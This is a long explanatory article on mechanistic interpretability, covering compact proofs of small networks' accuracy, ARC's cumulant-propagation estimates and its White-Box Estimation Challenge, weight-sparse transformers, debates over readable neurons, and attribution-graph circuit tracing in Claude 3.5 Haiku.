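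They trained 150 more networks to see how common the mechanism is. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. The strip calculation was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies in these 100 networks. For those frequencies, the median proved limit was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

The close look at the neurons also solved a puzzle. The network's scores fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula, although its attention is constant and it should be using the pizza method. The clock formula explained 98% of the variation and the pizza formula 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker wave in each neuron, at twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

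−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 2 and 6 modulo 7. For that pair, cos(w(a − b)) is −0.90, so the extra term compensates by raising the score of the right answer.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Proofs can also help when researchers disagree about what a network does. Modular addition is a group operation, which combines two things into a third of the same kind. Another group operation is doing one rearrangement of five objects after another. The 120 possible rearrangements form the group S₅. Small networks can learn to combine them, and researchers have published conflicting accounts of how the networks do it.

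According to *A Toy Model of Universality*, the network represents each rearrangement as a square table of numbers, multiplies the two tables and compares the result with every possible answer. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the neurons instead recognise subsets, such as all the rearrangements that move object 2 to place 4. If the answer lies outside a neuron's subset, that neuron favours the answers outside it.

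Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but leave out how the neurons work together. In their own account, the network stores a set of points that every rearrangement merely swaps around. For three objects, these would be the corners of an equilateral triangle. For S₅, they are usually five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. There is at least one neuron for each pair of points b and b′, and together they give an answer the score

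−Σ (b · σb′) × ReLU(a · (b − b′))

The sum is over all pairs, a is a fixed direction, and σ is the rearrangement by which the answer differs from the correct one. The dots are dot products, which measure how closely two directions align.

The triangle shows why this works. If its corners are at distance 1 from the centre, the dot product of a corner with itself is 1, and with any other corner it is −½. For the right answer, σ leaves every corner in place. Each pair of different corners then contributes +½ times its ReLU, and a corner paired with itself contributes nothing because ReLU(0) is 0. For a wrong answer, σ moves some corner b′ onto another corner b, and that pair contributes −1 times its ReLU. The wrong answer therefore scores lower, provided the corners differ along the direction a.

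Wu and colleagues build an idealised network that follows the formula exactly. The formula depends only on σ, so this network's lead for the right answer is the same for all 120 × 120 = 14,400 inputs, and a single run is enough to find it. They then calculate how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right wherever the lead is larger than this difference.

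Wu and colleagues tested such proofs on 100 networks trained on S₅. Brute force confirmed 100% accuracy in 2.2 seconds per network. The proof based on swapped points took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. It guaranteed nothing for most of the others, and the average guarantee across all 100 was 50.4%. The proof based on subsets guaranteed 0% for every network. *A Toy Model of Universality* had left the ReLU step unexplained, and they could not get a useful bound from that account either.

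The failures also revealed that an explanation which seemed to fit all the networks fitted only about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found 45 that did not follow their formula. In some, the direction a varied from neuron to neuron, and in others, some pairs of points were missing. The average bound on the remaining 55 was 91.7%. Causal tracing was less useful here. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with interventions, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network for which that account could not be true.

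A bound of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, because the bound also depends on how someone turns the explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case assumptions about the subset account may have been harsher than necessary. They also had more reason to work hard on their own proof. Separate evidence for the new account comes from how often networks learn different representations. They learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another, which had puzzled earlier researchers because the two seem equally complicated. In the new account, the common one needs 5 points and at least 5² = 25 neurons, while the rare one needs 10 points and at least 10² = 100 neurons.

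The proof is only three times as fast as brute force, but this advantage would grow with the size of the group. The time the proof takes rises with the square of the number of elements, rather than the cube as with brute force.

### Proofs from crosscoders

In all these cases, people had to study the network and write the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross co-wrote, describes a way to produce a proof from an interpretation found by a computer. The interpretation is a crosscoder, a separate network trained to describe the activations of many layers at once. It represents each state of the model as a combination of a few features from a long list, and ideally each feature stands for something recognisable.

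The proof begins by assuming that the crosscoder's description is perfect. Someone can then read the model's outputs off the features without running the model. The rest of the work is to limit how wrong this description can be. The error after each layer obeys

new error ≤ K × old error + error added by this layer

where K is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. This is the compounding problem again. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 even if no layer added anything.

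The researchers want to save computation by sending each feature through a layer once, instead of sending every piece of text through it. This works only if the features don't interact, but ReLUs make them interact. Suppose a neuron receives 2 from its strongest feature and a total of −1.5 from the others. Its output is ReLU(0.5) = 0.5, but a calculation with the strongest feature alone gives 2, an error of 1.5. If the others totaled −0.1, the error would be 0.1.

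In a small language model that writes children's stories, with about 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of an average neuron's input. Training crosscoders with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the crosscoder's description, and to 80% with a 20% larger error. When each neuron in one layer received only its strongest feature, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty preserved 63% of the full crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

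The resulting bounds are informative for a single layer of neurons but vacuous for the whole model, as Gross had told Filan to expect. It was also unclear in the interview whether such a proof would be shorter than brute force. Gross estimated that checking how features interact takes roughly as many runs of the model as there are pairs of features. The crosscoder in the main experiments had 1,536 features, which makes about 2.4 million pairs, so the method would save time only on a collection of text large enough that brute force would need more runs than that. So far, the attempt has produced a useful measure of where features interfere with each other, but no guarantee about a language model.

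### Whether the noise can be removed

Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why random errors don't accumulate. If so, better interpretation can shorten a proof only up to a point. Beyond that point, the only way to show that the remaining errors are harmless is to calculate them.

Gross gave Filan several possible ways around this. One is to train the network a little further to remove the noise, if the noise does nothing. This seems feasible for the attention table, where the noise appears to serve no purpose. But the proof would then apply to the new network, not the original.

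Some noise comes from parts of the network that are useful elsewhere, so researchers can't simply delete it. For example, a network may store many features as random directions, which overlap only slightly when there are enough dimensions. Proving that no two of 50,000 such directions overlap much would require checking about 1.25 billion pairs. Gross suggests rearranging the network so that its directions follow a system, which would let a proof cover all the pairs at once. This is a much larger change than removing useless noise, and Gross said researchers still need to work it out.

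Filan suggested checking a random sample of the leftovers. If 1,000 random entries in a table are all small, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the entries are large. That still allows about a dozen large entries in a 64 × 64 table. Gross liked the idea but had not worked out how to combine such results from different parts of a network. Sampling would replace a proof with a statement about what is probably true, which may be enough to estimate average accuracy but not to rule out a rare failure.

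Gross also thinks researchers could prove what they can about the parts of a network that have structure and estimate the rest. This is close to the mechanistic estimates that ARC, which funded the work on the four-token transformers, is trying to develop.

Gross reported no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, as long as developers are willing to change their models to fit the explanation, but doesn't expect compact proofs for the models that companies deploy. For those, it seems possible at most to skip a few inputs that are nearly identical to others, such as a sentence that differs only in a capital letter, and run the model on all the rest.

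## Whether size or structure decides the difficulty

Random errors were the main obstacle for Gross and colleagues, because a proof has to allow for them all adding up. A mechanistic estimate can assume that they mostly cancel. Random errors cancel more completely when there are more of them, so a network with more neurons per layer can be easier to estimate than one with fewer. This and several other recent results suggest that the number of parameters matters less than how a network arranges its computation.

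### Wide networks with random weights

ARC tested the idea on untrained layered networks, whose weights are still random. The inputs are drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate each output's average over these inputs without running the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* describes the method, cumulant propagation, which carries a summary of all possible inputs through the network instead of one input at a time.

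A fairly simple version tracks the mean and variance of every neuron, along with the covariance of every pair, which measures how far two neurons rise and fall together:

1. At the input, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0.
2. A layer's weights W change the list of means μ to Wμ, and the table of variances and covariances Σ to WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. For the ReLUs, assume that each neuron's input is Gaussian. If it has mean m and standard deviation s, the average output is mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. A similar formula gives the variance. The covariance of two neurons shrinks roughly in proportion to the probability that each of them is on.
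4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer, then read off the means at the output.

The errors come from step 3, because after the first layer the inputs to the neurons are no longer exactly Gaussian. Suppose two neurons h₁ and h₂ each apply a ReLU to an independent Gaussian input with mean 0 and variance 1, and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂). The method estimates its average output as 0.329, but the true average is 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. This happens because h₁ and h₂ are each exactly 0 half the time, which makes their difference far from Gaussian. If the next neuron instead adds the outputs of 50 such neurons and subtracts those of 50 others, the sum is very nearly Gaussian and the estimate is only about 0.1% too high.

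More accurate versions also track how far the activations depart from a Gaussian, or bell curve. Means and covariances are the first two orders of a series called cumulants. The third order measures lopsidedness, for single neurons and for groups of up to three. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a Gaussian, so in a wide network the first few orders contain most of the information. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n neurons per layer, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

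Doubling the width at order 3 therefore divides the squared error by about eight, and the most efficient version of the method needs about eight times as much computation. Sampling would need eight times as many runs to get the same improvement, and each run would take four times as much computation, for a total of 32 times as much. In general, reaching a squared error of ε² on a network of width n takes time proportional to n²/ε² by sampling and n/ε² by ARC's best method. The proof applies to fairly small errors in networks of fixed depth whose nonlinear steps are polynomials. The evidence for ReLUs comes from experiments.

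For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the new method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. Efficiency here is measured in arithmetic operations. ARC acknowledges that sampling often takes less actual time, because nobody has optimised the new method for real hardware.

The cumulant method's advantage over sampling was greater for rare events. ARC changed the last step of the network so that the average output became the probability of exceeding a threshold. An event that happens once in 570,000 runs will almost certainly not occur in 5,695 runs, so sampling with that much computation is useless for estimating its probability. The cumulant method estimated such probabilities with a typical error of under 30%.

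The method becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. ARC conjectures that the squared error grows at most like (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers of width n, so the conjectured bound depends on the ratio of depth to width. With eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse.

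The four-layer networks with random weights have about 328,000 weights, and ARC can estimate their average outputs far more efficiently than by sampling. It still can't match sampling on the trained AlgZoo network with 432 parameters, so parameter count doesn't explain the difference. Random weights make all the higher-order effects small, whereas training can make a few of them large because they are useful, and the method can't identify which ones. ARC hopes to supply that information as the network trains, perhaps by separating the weights into a structured part and a random remainder. So far, ARC has shown that large networks are easy to estimate when they are untrained.

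### A contest between analysis and sampling

ARC wanted better methods for deep networks, so it ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants wrote programs that take the weights of a random network and estimate the average output of every neuron in its last layer. Entrants could use any method, including sampling. The score was the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, with a floor on that share. The budget was enough to run each network about 65,000 times.

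The networks changed between the two main phases:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Parameters | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Layers divided by neurons per layer | 1/8 | 1/64 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, and that the organisers made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2 to help methods like cumulant propagation.

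According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, an entrant's survey of the published methods, depth was such a problem because an error in a neuron's estimated mean stays about the same size from one layer to the next in these networks, so the errors from all 32 layers add up. Successive doublings of depth multiplied the error of ARC's third-order method by 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8. Another entrant, jamesrahenry, measured where the two approaches break even. With 64 neurons per layer, sampling overtook the other approach at about 24 layers, but with 1,024 it had not done so by 48. The Phase 1 networks were almost exactly at the break-even point.

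Entrants then improved the sampling. The networks have no biases, so doubling an input doubles every output, and only the input's direction needs sampling. Two teams independently replaced random directions with the same set of 66,048 evenly spread ones. Another team used the weights to find neurons that are almost always on or off, and used its samples for the rest. The programs therefore can't be divided neatly into those that read the weights and those that only ran the network.

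A good estimate may not be an explanation. In the analytic approach, multiplying a second-order estimate by 0.992 cut its squared error to about a third. Two teams found nearly the same factor by trial and error, and nobody has derived it. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) discourage this kind of tuning and favor methods that improve understanding.

The Phase 2 networks had eight times as many parameters as before, but an eighth of the ratio of depth to width. If ARC's conjecture about depth is right, the limit on the third-order error should fall by a factor of 8³ = 512. The results so far fit this prediction. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo describes a third-order method that scored about 200 times better than pure sampling and ranked around tenth on the public leaderboard in September. It used about a quarter of the budget, while the version in ARC's paper would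 have needed 3.7 times the budget. The largest single reduction came from rearranging the calculation without changing its result, and a smaller one came from storing the effects of earlier layers less precisely. 504aldo didn't know what the leading teams were doing. Submissions closed on 17 October, and AIcrowd does not appear to have published the final results as of early December 2026.

### Training with most weights at zero

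ARC's random networks are easy to estimate because they have no particular structure. Researchers at OpenAI instead trained networks to have a structure that people can read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

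In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every number in the residual stream, so the network can spread one concept over hundreds of places. A neuron with only a few connections can't read or write a concept spread that widely.

To test whether this helps, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a program, such as closing quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%, while fixing every neuron outside the circuit at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Deleting the circuit alone severely damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the model could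 not adequately replace it.

The sparse model's quotation-mark circuit has nine connections, each of which is a single weight. One neuron in the first block is positive for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark. Somani's circuit for a similar task has only three connections, but they run between whole components such as attention heads, and a single head in a model of that size contains almost 200,000 weights.

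A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for "open bracket" over all the text so far, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The explanation correctly predicted a failure that the researchers had not used to find the circuit, which is strong evidence for it.

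Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of size directly. When they widened a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted text better and its circuits became smaller. The wider model had more neurons, with fewer connections per neuron. In this sense, the bigger network was easier to interpret. Making a model sparser at a fixed width also made its circuits smaller, but it predicted text less well.

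Sparse models are easier to interpret, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. Training networks to be verifiable involves a similar tradeoff.

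The circuits are also less tidy than the best examples suggest. Gao and colleagues chose three that looked simple and worked them out by hand, which took about a day each. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine that matter for the task. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and some smaller parts left out of the explanation have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without already knowing what task it performs.

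To apply the method to existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with extra layers that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. They describe these results as preliminary.

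*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for explanations of single weights. It examines a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a dense language model with 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models were individually interpretable, far more than in the dense ones. Most of the parameters in a sparse model are zero and need no explanation.

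### Shared attention

Researchers usually can't choose how sparse an existing model is, but models also differ in the design of their attention heads. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that this design predicts a circuit's concentration better than parameter count does.

An attention head matches queries against keys to determine which values to copy. In standard attention, each head computes its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share keys and values, which saves memory when the model runs. Most leading models now use this design or something similar.

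Venkatesh compared three models from the Pythia family, which uses standard attention, with three from the Qwen2.5 family, which uses grouped-query attention. The three tasks were the indirect-object task from Wang and colleagues, continuing a repeated random sequence, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. In the repeated-sequence task, a model that has seen A followed by B should predict B the next time A appears. For each task, Venkatesh disabled attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to reduce performance by 80%.

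| Model | Parameters | Indirect object | Repeated sequence | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 5 | could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The last column covers facts that all three models in a family know. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 8 instead of 1 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model.) On every task, the largest Qwen2.5 model needed fewer deletions than any Pythia model, including one with less than a fortieth as many parameters. Within the Pythia family, the number of deletions did not rise steadily with size.

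The experiment shows that a larger model doesn't always have a more scattered circuit, but it is much weaker evidence that grouped-query attention is the reason. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two model families also differ in training data, training methods and how they divide text into tokens, and that only a comparison of otherwise identical models could isolate the effect of attention. The prompts for the facts task also had a different format in each family.

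The counts may not be comparable either. In each layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 12 heads share two sets of keys and values, so disabling one set disrupts six heads. A circuit can look more concentrated just because the experiment removes larger parts of the model at a time.

A low head count also doesn't mean that anyone understands the circuit. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer. Every later layer depends on the first, so that head might do some basic processing that almost any task needs. Disabling a random head in a middle layer did no damage, but that doesn't rule this out. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has many more heads, but they could explain what each group contributes.

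### Whether single neurons are readable

All these attempts would be easier if each neuron had a single, recognisable function. For years, many researchers believed that neurons generally don't. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

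The usual explanation was superposition, which means storing more features than there are neurons. Suppose a network has to store three features in two numbers. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two stored numbers by the two numbers in that feature's direction, adds the results and applies a ReLU. If only one feature is present, that feature scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. If two features are present, each scores 0.5 instead of 1, so the network loses little as long as features rarely occur together. But the first stored number depends on all three features, so nobody can interpret it on its own. A network with three stored numbers could use a separate one for each feature.

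Superposition could make a small, dense network harder to read than a larger, sparser one that does the same job, because the small network packs many features into few neurons. AlgZoo may contain an example, since ARC's hand-built network for finding the second-largest number needs 22 neurons and the trained one uses only 16. However, ARC has not shown that superposition makes the trained network difficult to read. The results from Gao and colleagues are better evidence, because extra width made circuits smaller in their experiments.

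In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron has always detected a single feature, and people had described it badly.

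Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* compares versions of Inception that have the same size and training data but different architectures. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of Inception v1. In later versions with an improved architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes the earlier result to the network's design and to weak tools for studying it. The improvements were meant to help deep layers learn, and nobody had expected them to make the neurons easier to interpret.

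Other groups have reached similar conclusions about language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as those made with sparse autoencoders, which work like crosscoders but on one layer at a time. Anthropic, whose researchers had helped popularise sparse autoencoders, has also reconsidered them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) summarise Anthropic's finding that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that single neurons, with no extra training, generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

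Because Anthropic's description includes the words "at the same time", a neuron can satisfy it and still contribute different concepts in different contexts. Someone who wants to know what the neuron does would then have to list the contexts as well as the concepts.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call neurons sparse, easy to describe and predictable in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They tested sparsity on a language model with 35 billion parameters that uses only some of its blocks of neurons, called experts, for each token. When they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

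That figure comes from a single model. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 35 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many per token.

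*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that ARC's Jacob Hilton estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Most neurons could still be readable if Hilton is right, because people can recognise what a neuron responds to without knowing how the network computes its answer. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) finds the work well thought through but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. A small rise in average loss is also weak evidence about how a network handles unusual inputs, where the neurons that the test switches off could matter most.

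Cammarata's comparison weakens the best-known example of superposition, but it doesn't show that small networks never use superposition. It also supports the view that size alone doesn't determine how readable a network is, since the two versions of Inception were equally large. The measurements by inneratom-ai suggest a limit to how much readable neurons help. Even if each neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model is easier to read than those in the smallest, someone explaining a single prediction has to read about 20 times as many.

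## Whether results on small networks carry over to large language models

Results on small networks could carry over to large language models in three ways. Large models might contain the same mechanisms that researchers found in small ones. The methods used to study small networks might work on large models, even if they reveal different mechanisms. Or researchers might be able to prove properties of large models, as they can for small ones.

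### Mechanisms that appear at both sizes

The induction head is the best-known mechanism that researchers first worked out in very small transformers. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". A transformer with two layers of attention heads and no blocks of neurons can complete it with "Sally". A head in the first layer records at each position which word came just before, so the position of "Sally" records "Aunt". An induction head in the second layer finds a position whose record matches the current word and copies the word at that position. Sawant and Krejčí note that induction heads emerge suddenly during training, with a sharp drop in the model's errors.

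Large models continue such patterns too. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried the Aunt Sally example on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their method showed that information about the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not why the model attended to that word. They think induction is a reasonable guess. The evidence that Haiku uses the same mechanism is therefore mostly that it behaves the same way. Venkatesh's results provide some support, since a few sets of heads accounted for most of the ability to continue repeated sequences in the Qwen2.5 models.

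Addition shows more clearly how a mechanism can change. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features (the units of a more readable network trained to imitate the model) track roughly how large the numbers are and indicate a sum of about 92. Others track only the last digits, 6 and 9, and indicate that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. The last-digit features repeat every ten numbers, so this part of the calculation is addition modulo 10, much like the modular addition that Nanda and colleagues found in a small transformer.

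Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by suppressing some of the features. Without the features for a final digit of 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9. Without the features for a final digit of 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92. The two paths are real, but this account of them does not predict every answer.

The model also needs an intermediate step between the digits and their sum. Suppose a single feature were meant to switch on whenever two digits add up to 5. Its input is a weighted sum, with one contribution from each digit, so

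input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

If both inputs on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too, and the feature will also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Haiku avoids this with features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Later features combine many such entries.

In the small transformer, a few waves produced the whole answer. Ameisen and colleagues describe Haiku's method as several heuristics working in parallel, almost none of which gives the full answer until the last layers. They cite separate work that found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 in language models' representations of numbers, which fits the clock algorithm. But some of the features they found in Haiku, such as one for sums that begin with 95, can't be described as waves. Someone who knew only the small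 network would therefore recognise only part of Haiku's mechanism.

According to Sawant and Krejčí, efforts to understand large models would be practically doomed if similar networks did not form similar circuits, because every model could have its own procedure for every task. The evidence so far is mixed. Induction and periodic arithmetic seem to recur across models, but Zhong and colleagues found different algorithms for the same task in small networks, and Sun and Toneva found little similarity between the ways GPT-2 and Pythia models pick out an indirect object. Researchers can treat a mechanism found in a small model as a hypothesis about a large one, but they still have to test it there.

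### Tracing circuits in larger models

An early test of whether the methods carry over used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how it answers multiple-choice questions. They tried to explain only how the model finds the letter of the right answer, not how it determines which answer is right.

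Causal tracing and the other standard tools worked on a large model, picking out a small set of important attention heads and blocks of neurons. Some of the heads seemed to represent an answer's place in the list, such as "third item", but this explanation was only partly right when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random labels. They still could not say exactly what the important heads and neurons did.

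Later work tried to make the parts themselves easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues trained a replacement network, which imitates the model's blocks of neurons with features that are mostly inactive at any moment. Theirs is a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder reads what goes into one block and predicts what comes out. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's block and every later one:

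features at layer l = JumpReLU(Eₗ × residual stream at layer l)

predicted output of block l = sum over layers k ≤ l of Dₖₗ × features at layer k

Here E and D are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU returns zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises active features. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for an average token.

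Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes two ways to use such a network. In a full replacement model, the transcoder's predictions replace the output of every block, so its errors affect everything that follows. In a local replacement model, researchers add back the difference between each prediction and the block's real output. Ameisen and colleagues also fix the attention weights and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps at their values for one prompt. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but not necessarily on any other.

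With those quantities fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum, which researchers can draw as an attribution graph. The nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs and the errors that had to be added back. The strength of a connection is the activity of the earlier feature multiplied by its weight on the later one. Suppose that a feature for "say Austin" receives:

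| Source | Activity × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 2 × 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "capital" feature | 1 × 0.8 | 0.8 |
| error | (added back) | 0.4 |
| Total | | 2.2 |

A researcher can trace the first two contributions back to earlier features and eventually to words in the prompt. The error has no incoming connections, so the researcher can't trace it back any further. In this invented example, the error supplies 18% of the input.

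A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove those with little influence on the output, then group related features by hand. The removal typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the model's behaviour.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to study how Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a more direct path that skipped Texas. To test the Texas step on the real model, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that Haiku uses the intermediate step, because the experiment changed only that step and the answer changed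 accordingly.

### What the graphs leave out

The full replacement model is still a poor substitute for the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on an 18-layer model, using prompts where the original predicted the correct next token with a probability below 80%. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's on only half of these prompts. The match would presumably be better on easier prompts, but a replacement that differs this often can't be a complete account of the model.

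The errors were also larger for the larger model. The 18-layer model's transcoder, with 10 million features, left a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, while Haiku's transcoder left 21.7% with three times as many features. Adding features did reduce the error within each model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but this comparison is no reason to expect the errors to disappear as models grow.

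Errors matter most on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph did not show how the model had recognised the request.

The graphs also leave out what determines where the model attends, because they hold attention fixed. In the Aunt Sally example, the graph shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph connects the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The Chinchilla study examined the attention heads directly, so the newer method is less informative about attention than the older one. Researchers have since extended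 attribution graphs to cover attention, although many questions about it remain open.

Even an accurate imitation may work differently from the original. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the local replacement model and the real one, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, and larger transcoders did no better on this test. Errors also compounded in the proofs by Gross and colleagues.

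Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published case studies from these successes, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model does. Failures can also be hard to interpret. When they studied how Haiku writes rhyming poems, they found features for the planned rhyme in about half the poems. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

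Despite these gaps, several groups have built their own versions of the method, mostly for open models with a few billion parameters or fewer, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features. They reproduced many of the original findings but also found parts they could not interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs as one of several practical tools when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Haiku. People can therefore run the method on frontier models and sometimes learn something from it.

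### Bounds on the gap between a model and its replacement

People who rely on a replacement network need to know how much it can differ from the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use a verifier to prove limits on this difference, both for single sentences and for whole sets of similar ones. They studied transcoders and sparse autoencoders, which approximate the residual stream using a small number of active features.

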